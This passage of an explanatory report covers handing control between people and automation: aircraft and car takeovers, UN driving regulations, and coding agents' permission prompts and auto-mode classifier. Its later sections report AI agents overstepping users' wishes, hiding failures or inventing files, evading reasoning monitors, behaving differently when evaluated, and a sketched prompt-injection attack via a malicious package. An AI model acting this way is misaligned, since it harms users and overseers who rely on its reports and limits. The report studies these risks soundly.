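| How often the reason arises | Very rarely | Continuously, if the sensor is faulty |
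| After the pilot overrides | She keeps control | It can act again about five seconds later |
| What pilots knew | They knew the system and how to override it | Most had never heard of it |

Boeing's redesign addressed several of these points. According to Boeing, MCAS now activates only if both sensors agree, and it responds only once to a false reading. Its effect is also limited, so a pilot can always overcome it with the control column.

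Either of the first two changes would probably have saved Lion Air 610. The right-hand sensor was working, so comparing the two sensors would have kept MCAS off. If MCAS had acted only once, the captain's first correction would have been enough. The limit would still protect the aircraft if both sensors failed in the same way.

Telling the crew about MCAS would have helped, but the evidence for this safeguard is weaker. The crew on the previous flight survived without knowing about it. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew had more information, because Boeing had told airlines after the first crash how to turn off the stabilizer motor. They turned it off, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabilizer enough by hand. After the motor came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

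Besides the formal power to override, the pilot therefore needs to recognise the problem in time, have the strength and attention to correct it, and be able to make the correction last. The comparison with Auto GCAS on the F-16 has limits, though. Few tasks have a trigger as clear as an imminent crash into the ground, which is rare and fairly easy to define. MCAS, by contrast, had to adjust how an airliner handled in ordinary manual flight.

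### What happens to people who only watch

When a machine does most of the work, the person supervising it can lose situation awareness, meaning her grasp of what is around her, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A driver who looks up after ten minutes of reading may see a lorry ahead at once, but she may need longer to notice that it is braking, and longer still to realise that a car in the next lane leaves her no room to swerve. Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that more automation makes this loss of awareness more likely, which makes a handover harder.

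Complacency means checking a machine less carefully than its failures warrant, usually because it has worked well so far. In 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at her phone. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the software did not classify her correctly or predict her path. An attentive driver would probably have had time to brake.

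Reliable automation encourages complacency, so it is not just a personal failing. If a driver has to intervene only once in 10,000 kilometres, she will watch the road for hours without noticing any benefit. As the automation improves, she also gets less practice at driving, and the situations left to her tend to be the hardest. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983, long before automated cars were on sale.

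Mode confusion can affect even someone who is paying close attention. In 1992, an Airbus A320 on its way to Strasbourg crashed into a mountain, killing 87 people. The investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode, in which the same digits meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times as steep. Similarly, a driver might believe that a car's software is still steering when it has switched off.

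These three problems need different remedies. A better picture of the surroundings helps a driver who has lost situation awareness, but she may still not know which mode the car is in. A clear mode display helps with that confusion only if she is still looking at it.

### How long drivers take to respond

Engineers distinguish levels of driving automation partly by what they expect of the driver. At Level 2, the driver must watch the road while the car steers and controls its speed. At Level 3, she may do something else but must take over when the car alerts her, so the alert has to come early enough for her to do so.

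*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants in total. Takeover time was the time from a takeover request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car travels 98 metres in 2.72 seconds and 715 metres in 19.79 seconds.

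To find out what makes people slower, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiments.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 s |
| Looking at something without holding it, instead of doing nothing | +0.29 s |
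| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Receiving a takeover request instead of having to notice the event | −0.58 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies, so they are less certain than the others.

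The distraction results suggest that what a driver is holding can matter more than what she is looking at. A driver holding a tablet has to put it down before she can steer. A screen built into the car avoids this problem, and the software can turn the screen off when she needs to pay attention.

Drivers take over much faster when the situation is more urgent. They took 2.25 seconds on average in highly urgent situations, 3.03 in moderately urgent ones and 3.95 when there was little urgency. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, they took 19.8 seconds, presumably because they could have responded sooner but had no reason to hurry. A long takeover time can therefore be a sign of a comfortable handover, while a driver who takes over quickly may have had no time to look around.

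An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues cite, shows how extra time is used. The last column below is the difference between the first two.

| Time available | Average takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

With four more seconds available, drivers waited 1.9 seconds longer before acting but had 2.1 seconds more left afterwards. A designer who judged the system by takeover time alone would choose the three-second warning, the worst of the four.

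An average is also a poor basis for a safety limit, because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. In the experiment with the countdown, the standard deviation was 9.3 seconds, so a driver one standard deviation slower than average took 29.1 seconds. Across the studies, times varied much more between drivers in conditions with longer average times (a correlation of 0.82). Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times.

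Another meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, covers 51 studies and finds that alerts shortened takeover times by 64.7%. This is a much larger benefit than the 0.58 seconds Zhang and colleagues found, which is only about a fifth of their overall average. Head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road, shortened takeover times by 14.8%. The two analyses disagree about traffic, since higher traffic volumes went with faster responses in the newer set of studies. Both results are plausible, because dense traffic gives a driver more to check but can also make her feel she has to act quickly.

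Nearly all of this evidence comes from driving simulators, and only five of the 129 studies used real cars. Participants in a simulator know that something is likely to happen within the hour and that a crash will not hurt them. A commuter who has used the system every day for a year without a takeover request could be much slower to respond to one.

### From hands on the wheel to driving well

Takeover time ends with the driver's first action, even if it is a bad one. Before that, she has to notice the signal, look at the road, work out what is happening, choose a response, and move her hands and feet into position. She can do some of these things out of order. She may grab the wheel when she hears the alarm and only then look for the reason.

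It takes considerably longer to drive well again. In a simulator study published by Merat and colleagues in 2014, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after taking over, more than ten times the average takeover time in the meta-analysis. A car that hands over control once it detects a hand on the wheel could therefore hand it to someone who is not yet ready to drive.

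Reviewers have tried to derive a minimum warning time from such results. According to one earlier review cited by Zhang and colleagues, less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to another, ten seconds is adequate. These estimates are reasonable for getting a driver to respond, but ten seconds may still be too short for a complicated junction or a driver who has been asleep.

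A car could give more notice by looking further ahead. Wiehr and colleagues proposed a planner that simulates the consequences of the car's intended actions and looks for situations the car could not handle. The car could then request a takeover earlier, explain the reason, or choose another route that avoids the handover. They planned to compare a simple beep with versions that added an early request, an explanation afterwards, or both, but reported no results. Early warnings also help only with problems the car can predict, which excludes events such as a load falling from a lorry.

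### The timed sequence in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the first international rules for cars that let the driver look away. It covers automated lane keeping on roads that have a barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. The original version, in force since January 2021, allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. The amended version allows up to 130 km/h, but only if the car can change lanes by itself during an emergency stop. UN treaty records list 57 parties to the regulation.

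When the car can't continue, it issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand". It keeps driving while it waits. If the driver does not respond, it carries out a minimum risk manoeuvre, usually by slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. The sequence at 130 km/h might go like this:

| Time since the request | What the car does if the driver does not respond |
|---|---|
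| 0 s | Warns her and turns off films or other entertainment on the car's own screens |
| 4 s at the latest | Makes the warning stronger, for example by shaking the seat |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts to slow down |
| About 19 s | Comes to a stop |

The last figure assumes the car slows at 4 m/s², the normal limit for this manoeuvre. It travels 361 metres in the first ten seconds and needs another 163 to stop, for a total of 524 metres. If the reason for the request is known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the car has to issue the request early enough to stop before it gets there.

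In the notation that Scerri and colleagues used for their office assistants, this is H(10)A, which means asking the human, waiting ten seconds and then acting alone. Under the regulation, what the car does if the driver fails to respond is set in advance and does not depend on the driver. Stopping in a motorway lane minimises the risk but does not remove it, since other cars may run into the stationary one. The amended regulation therefore allows cars to drive at more than 60 km/h only if they can change lanes during the manoeuvre.

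The regulation does not expect a driver to deal with sudden emergencies. The car has to brake or swerve by itself if it would otherwise need to brake at 5 m/s² or more to avoid a collision. It must also avoid slower cars that cut in front of it, provided that it could see them moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds and that the time to collision is greater than

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here v is the difference between the two cars' speeds. At 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds, less than half the average takeover time. In more difficult cases, the car may fail to avoid the collision, but it is still not allowed to switch itself off and leave the problem to the driver.

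Under this regulation, the driver may override the car at any time, and the car may not take control back from her. This protects her from a conflict like the one on Lion Air 610. It protects her less if she grabs the wheel in a panic or brushes against it while reaching for her phone. The car must also record these exchanges of control, which will matter when courts decide who was responsible after an unanswered takeover request.

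### What the newer UN rules change

In June 2026, a UN forum approved rules for automated driving in general, including cars that need no driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives the main requirements. An automated car must drive at least as well as a competent human. Its manufacturer must have an audited system for managing safety, show that the car poses no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring how it performs on the road.

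The rules come in two legal forms with nearly the same content. One is a global technical regulation, which the forum established on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that 12 parties voted for it, including China, the European Union and the United States, and three abstained. The regulation doesn't apply to any car automatically. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the American road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each country is expected to start incorporating it into its own law, and may give written notice if it can't.

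The other form is UN Regulation 185, under the same treaty as Regulation 157. It is not yet in force, although UN News expected it to take effect in about a month. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the draft on 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

For changes of control, the most important difference is whether a car relies on a person as a fallback. A car that does not must always be able to reach a safe state alone. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* describes the UN rules as the first globally harmonised framework to include such vehicles. If one has a steering wheel, its passenger may still want to drive but does not have to.

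Some governments want stricter rules on handing control back to the driver. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations, summarises proposals that Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group submitted in autumn 2026. These would require a car to combine a visual signal with sound or vibration throughout the handover, and to strengthen the warning if the driver didn't start to re-engage. The car would also have to suspend entertainment when the handover began, as Regulation 157 already requires for the car's own screens.

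The proposals also change the test of whether a driver is ready. She would have to be in a position to use the controls, look at the relevant parts of the scene and respond suitably to the handover, but she would no longer have to touch the steering wheel. This test is closer to what the research on takeover quality recommends. If she did not meet these conditions in time, the car would cancel the handover, bring itself to a safe state and tell her why.

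A more radical proposal is for the car to reduce its control gradually during the handover, and to increase it again if the vehicle begins to behave unsafely. In Dragan and Srinivasa's blending formula, α would fall from 1 towards 0 but could rise again on the way. This would help a driver who turned the wheel too sharply in the first few seconds, but it could work against one swerving around debris that the car's sensors had missed. The experience with MCAS suggests limiting how strongly and how often the car may take back control, and letting a deliberate correction by the driver override it.

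Another proposal would let a car that needs no fallback driver refuse a passenger's request to drive if she did not appear available. Refusing is sensible if she is drunk or half asleep. But it reverses the principle in Regulation 157 that the driver can always take over, and it would leave her without control if the car misjudged her.

None of these proposals is part of the rules yet. The working group that will consider them is due to hold its first official meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and it has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

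### Driverless taxis that ask for advice

A driverless taxi has nobody in the front seat to take over, so help has to come from elsewhere. A British paper for the UN working group, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, distinguishes four kinds of remote support. Remote termination disables automated driving until somebody permits it again. Remote fleet management is monitoring the cars without driving them. In remote driving, a remote operator steers the car. In remote assistance, the operator gives the car information while it does all the driving.

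Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, described its remote assistance service in 2024 as similar to phoning a friend. When one of its cars meets an unclear situation, it can send a question to a human agent, such as whether a row of cones closes the whole road. The agent sees the car's camera images and answers or suggests a path. Waymo says that the car does not rely on the answer alone and stays in control throughout.

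This division of roles avoids much of the trouble with takeover requests, because the car initiates the question and keeps control while the agent supplies only judgement. The agent doesn't have to find the pedals or steady the wheel, and a one-second delay in the video link will not make the car swerve. The car can still brake if a child runs into the road while the agent is reading the question.

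Keeping the driving task with the car protects against her slow reactions, but much less against her errors of judgement, which can still cause an accident. Suppose a car asks whether a stopped school bus is letting children off, and she wrongly answers that it isn't. The car asked because it could not tell, so it may be unable to recognise her mistake. She also starts with no situation awareness, since she may have been looking at a different city a moment earlier.

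The arrangement also depends on cars not all sending questions at once. Suppose 1,000 taxis each send one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. On average, 8.3 agents are busy, so a team of 12 can keep up. If something leads every car to send ten questions an hour, answering them all would require 83 agents. The team of 12 can answer only 1,440 of the 10,000 questions that arrive each hour, so many cars have to wait.

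In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's cars can treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for a human agent to confirm that it was safe to continue. The company reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day. However, so many requests arrived at once that answers were delayed, and some cars stood still and added to the congestion.

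Asking a question can thus be sensible for one car but harmful when a whole fleet does it. Waiting was the cautious choice for each taxi, but a stationary taxi at a junction can block buses and fire engines. Like the Electric Elves, a car should stop waiting once the delay does too much harm, but this requires a safe alternative, such as pulling over.

The first versions of the new UN rules do not cover remote assistance, which GlobalAutoRegs lists among the topics left for later work. The British paper suggests agreeing on definitions first, and then possibly setting requirements for what a car does when expected help does not arrive. In the United States, NHTSA is considering a chapter on remote assistance in its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027.

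## Software agents: questions, plans and permission prompts

A Waymo taxi asks its remote helper one narrow question at a time and always does the driving itself. A language-model agent and its user have more to settle: what the job is, who does each part, and what the agent may do without asking. Either side can reopen these points during the work. Wang and Lu (2025) call such collaboration a "negotiated process" in *Interaction, Process, Infrastructure*.

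### Agreeing on a plan

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Suppose an employee asks it to book a shuttle to work for the next day. If the request is unclear, the agent asks about it. It then proposes a plan as a short list of steps in ordinary language. The employee corrects the booking link and the pick-up point, and the agent starts work only when she accepts the plan.

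The user and the agent share a browser window. She can interrupt the agent, choose a different seat herself and hand the browser back. Later the agent asks her to enter her payment details and approve the booking. If the plan stops working, the agent drafts a new one, which she must also approve.

A permission prompt is an agent's request that a person approve an action before the agent carries it out. To decide when Magentic-UI should show one, its developers sorted actions by whether the user could undo them. The agent can always scroll down a page without approval but always needs approval to upload a file. Clicking a button could do anything from opening a menu to paying a bill, so a separate language model checks whether a click needs approval.

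To measure how much a little human help improves an agent's accuracy, Mozannar and colleagues had another language model play the user on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, files and calculations. Alone, the agent answered 30.3% correctly. With a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each question, it answered 51.9% correctly. The agent asked for help on only 10% of the questions, but the simulated user also commented on the agent's plans and supplied the final answer to 18% of the questions. It accidentally gave away the answer in about 6% of the others.

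Twelve people then tried the system for an hour each, running three tasks at once, such as ordering a pizza and comparing the prices of aquarium tickets. Many edited the plan before the agent started, mostly to add their own preferences. Changing it later was harder, and one participant complained that the agent "had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Six saw no need for the agent to ask before adding an item to a shopping basket, while others wanted prompts for payments and emails. Four wanted the prompts to offer a third option besides yes and no.

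Several users preferred to leave the agent running in the background, and one said that watching it the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". But another found it hard to work out afterwards what the agent had done. A third noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway.

### Dividing the steps and dropping the turns

Cocoa, an editor for research notes, lets the user decide who does each step of a plan. A switch beside each step assigns it to her or to the agent, and the agent pauses when it reaches one of her steps. If she rewrites a step, the software replaces any later steps that no longer fit.

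Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) compared their system, Cocoa, with a chat window that used the same underlying agent. Sixteen researchers tried both on questions from their own projects. They rated Cocoa easier to steer than the chat (a median of 4 out of 5, against 3) and about as easy to use, but did not rate its results as significantly more useful. Of the 86 steps they completed in Cocoa, they edited 28 and reassigned 15.

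In these sessions, most people gave every step to the agent because they were curious about it or short of time. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own research and kept more of the work for themselves, including strategic decisions, close reading and developing new ideas. One often kept the last step because it contained the project's main innovation, which they did not trust the agent to handle. Seven volunteers is a small sample, but the change suggests that a short test is a poor way to predict how people will eventually want to divide the work.

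A chat window also makes the user and the agent take turns. In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) built a shared workspace where either can act or send messages at any time, and the software notifies both of changes. Twenty professionals tried it for travel planning and 20 for data analysis, with and without enforced turns. In each group, 70% preferred working without enforced turns.

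In the main experiment, 99 people completed 150 tasks with an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They preferred the joint result to an agent's solo work for 86% of the travel plans, 74% of the data analyses and 66% of the literature reviews. They may have judged the joint work more generously because they had helped to shape it.

Shao and colleagues also measured how evenly the two sides shared the initiative. They counted messages that directed the work or established a shared understanding. If the user sent a share p of these, the score is

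H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The score is 1 if both sides took the initiative equally often and 0 if only one side did. Travel planning averaged 0.88, equivalent to a 70 to 30 split, and literature reviews averaged 0.63, equivalent to 84 to 16. Reviews also had the lowest satisfaction, at 3.06 out of 5, because users had firm views about how to organise the papers and often had to direct the agent step by step. Data analysis had the highest satisfaction, 4.06, with a score of only 0.74, so an even split is not always best.

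Communication failed in 65% of the sessions. Agents worked without telling the user what they were doing, did not say that they had finished, or summarised their work inadequately. The models date from 2024, so this rate may not apply to current agents.

Users can also negotiate with an agent over what it takes into account. *Mixed-Initiative Context* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Contextify, a chat system that displays the conversation as a map. The user can exclude old messages from the AI's later reasoning. The AI can suggest moving a side topic onto its own branch, but nothing changes unless the user agrees.

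### How often users interrupt and agents ask

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) covers its use in late 2025 and early 2026, when by default it asked the user before each action.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners check each step in advance, while experienced users watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. Experienced users may also have given Claude harder tasks, which need more correction.

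Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. These were the most common reasons on each side:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To fill in technical background or correct Claude | 32% |
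| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Users might not have needed to make some of their corrections if Claude had asked first. These figures cannot show whether that is true, because Claude itself classified the reasons and the analysis did not test whether Claude asked at the right moments.

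People were less involved in more complex tasks. Among agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. A person can easily approve the single step needed to correct a line of code, but a long project may have hundreds of steps.

### What people do with permission prompts

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. The two rates also reflect different decisions, since a user may reject a harmless plan because she wants the work done another way. Still, a plan shows her a whole approach, which is more likely to hold her attention than one more command after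 dozens of others.

Many users had already found ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed certain commands to run automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

Anthropic then tested how well people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automatic check.

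The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check blocked 89%. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both would have stopped only six more commands than the check alone, for a total of 89.6%. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that the check missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to recognise too.

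Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less and less attention to prompts because nearly all are harmless. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. If the command's position was not random, the people who saw it late may have been those who worked and clicked faster.

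The study is useful for comparing people with software on the same commands, but it is a weaker guide to how people behave in their own work. The testers had no code of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A developer who had spent a month building a database would probably look harder at a command to delete it. But the testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. Even if developers working on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would stop only 41%, less than half the check's rate.

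A check could score well by blocking almost everything, so it also matters how often it blocks safe commands. An earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff.

### How auto mode works

Anthropic calls the mode built on this check "auto mode". On 14 August 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, although users could choose another mode. In late October, Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps.

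Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the software decides which actions to allow. Claude may freely read and search files. It may also edit files inside the project folder, since programmers can usually review and reverse those changes. Most other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, go to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks them.

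The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reconsiders it with step-by-step reasoning. This second step reduced wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also let through more of the dangerous actions, raising the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

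The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations or the web pages and files Claude has read. Claude therefore cannot persuade it to approve an action. This also helps against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack an agent. However, the classifier may lack relevant information, such as where Claude got the number of a job it proposes to cancel.

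In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. A user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history, and approving one deletion does not mean approving the next.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and either looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if it is running with no user to ask.

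If 0.4% of actions are wrongly blocked, it would take about 5,000 actions to reach the limit of twenty blocks through errors alone, so reaching it is a fairly good sign of real trouble. Three wrong blocks in a row are more likely than the rate suggests, because Claude may try several versions of the same harmless action.

When an agent returns to manual approval, the user may no longer be following events, just as a driver may not be when a car asks her to take over. She may have been doing something else for an hour, and the testers' results give little reason to expect her to read the next prompt carefully. Her only advantage over the testers is that a series of blocks has warned her that something may be wrong.

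### How strong the other evidence is

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model found that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. This supports auto mode, but less strongly than an experiment would, because users chose their own mode and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

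Two outside companies attacked the system. One of them, the safety company Apollo Research, wrote synthetic attacks to get past the classifier. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment it was protecting, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Part of that test used attacks Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement was not just memorisation.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks off, so this result is mostly evidence about the models rather than about auto mode. Checks made a larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer.

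In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it and wants more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. He imagines a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running its tests, using a command that looks ordinary but steals the user's data. Willison would prefer to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, because that safeguard works even if neither the person nor the classifier spots the attack.

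### Why some changes still need a person

Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a company's customers depend on. If Claude attempted something dangerous once in 1,000 sessions and the classifier missed 11% of such attempts, about one attempt would get through every 9,000 sessions. That rate may be acceptable if the attempt wastes an hour of someone's work, but not if it erases every customer's records.

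This advice is compatible with the study in which people did so much worse than software, because that study measured people approving a stream of routine requests. Someone checking five commands before they reach a live database knows what is at stake and may not have approved 50 others first. Anthropic wrote in its earlier account that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action. The study did not measure how much such reviewers catch, so the advice is based more on the size of the possible damage than on evidence of their skill.

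*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), based on interviews conducted for Anthropic, describes some customers who already divide the work this way. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, uses auto mode for most work but checks each action himself when Claude can change live systems. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, another engineer reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they are sent. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these success stories to promote its own product, but the exceptions are sensible because a message cannot be unsent and a mistake in a live system affects people who never agreed to the risk.

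### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem goes beyond tedious prompts, and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". To oversee an agent, a person has to follow a rapid stream of actions, know the work well enough to notice mistakes, and keep questioning what she sees. Delegating the work gives her less practice at all three. Over time she may rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Bainbridge described this problem in 1983, and it now applies to software agents.

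They add that poor oversight could shape future agents. Companies often use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. A tired reviewer is more likely to approve a confident summary or a plan that is easy to skim. If developers treat her approval as evidence of success, training may favour agents that produce more such summaries and plans, even if nobody intends it, which makes the next reviewer less careful.

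Mitchell and colleagues want developers to make users think at a few important points. An agent could have the user write down her own decision before it shows its recommendation, or ask what assumption her approval depends on. It could also group related actions so that she can judge them as a whole. Software would check whatever does not need human judgement.

They want organisations that use agents to have reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks, and regularly do the underlying job without AI. Reviewers would neither benefit from approving the agent's output nor have to meet targets that reward speed. Organisations could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic did in its study, and give reviewers who miss them a rest or more training.

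One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise actions as part of a long plan. They agree that clearer explanations and logs help, but doubt that these will solve the problem, because an exhausted reviewer may not read them and a wrong explanation can mislead her. They also respond to the objection that better-aligned agents will need less oversight. Nobody has yet shown this, they argue, and training on the approvals of exhausted reviewers could make agents harder to oversee.

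The argument is plausible, but the evidence for lasting harm is weaker than the evidence for fatigue. The evidence for lasting harm comes largely from people's own reports and from studies of other uses of AI, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The decline among Anthropic's testers happened within a session, so a rest might have reversed it. The higher interruption rate among experienced users suggests that they had not stopped watching, although it doesn't show that they caught the important mistakes.

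The proposed remedies have drawbacks too. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. They also warn that measuring how carefully employees review an agent's work is a form of surveillance, which employers could use against them.

Anthropic and its critics agree that a person cannot usefully approve hundreds of routine commands. Anthropic responds by automating those approvals, giving users better ways to watch and interrupt, and training agents to ask when they are uncertain. It opposes rules that require a person to approve every action. Mitchell and colleagues would also automate some checks, but they want people to keep practising. According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, users will gradually get worse at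 the reviews that Anthropic still asks them to do.

### When an agent's reports are wrong or incomplete

Even a user who keeps her skills depends on what the agent tells her. If it reports that a file is missing, she can find the file, change the goal or do that step herself. If it doesn't mention the missing file, she may accept an incomplete result. If it invents the problem, she may give up on a task the agent could have done.

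Mitchell and colleagues point to research in which agents hid their failures from the people they worked for. Some gave unsupported results, replaced a source they could not reach, or made up files. Agents can also misrepresent what a software tool returned, or give reasons that did not drive their actions. An agent that could predict what its overseer was unlikely to check could hide a problem from her, for instance by choosing a particular plan or timing an explanation.

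An agent that hides a failure prevents the user from negotiating what to do about it. If it cannot reach a source and uses something else without telling her, she loses the chance to supply the source, accept a substitute or drop the question.

Permission checks offer little protection here because they look for harmful actions, and an agent can write a misleading summary without taking one. Claude Code's classifier does not read Claude's explanations, so it cannot check whether they are true.

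An agent can also respect its limits and still report badly, so the two need to be tested separately. In September 2026, OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its released version, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but Transformer reported that Astra can recognise when someone is evaluating it, so it might behave differently in ordinary use. Apollo Research, which had early access to Astra, concluded that this made Apollo's tests less useful.

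Reading a model's written reasoning can sometimes reveal what its reports leave out, but this method is becoming less dependable. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade monitors of their reasoning when testers instructed them to, although Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. Transformer reported that Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said publicly he was "deeply worried" by the trend because such monitoring has no good substitute yet.

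Mitchell and colleagues suggest two checks that do not rely on the agent's own account. Organisations can compare its summaries with the raw record of its actions, and they can give it impossible tasks, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether it admits it cannot do them. The impossible tasks would help find agents that fail to report obstacles. Detecting an agent that invents obstacles is harder, because someone has to know that the task was possible.

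## Why changing roles make responsibility hard to assign

Suppose an agent cannot open a file it needs, so it uses an outdated copy to write a report and does not tell its user. She sends the report to her client, who loses money because of it. She had control over whether to send the report, but she did not know the agent had used an outdated copy, and she may have had no practical way to find out.

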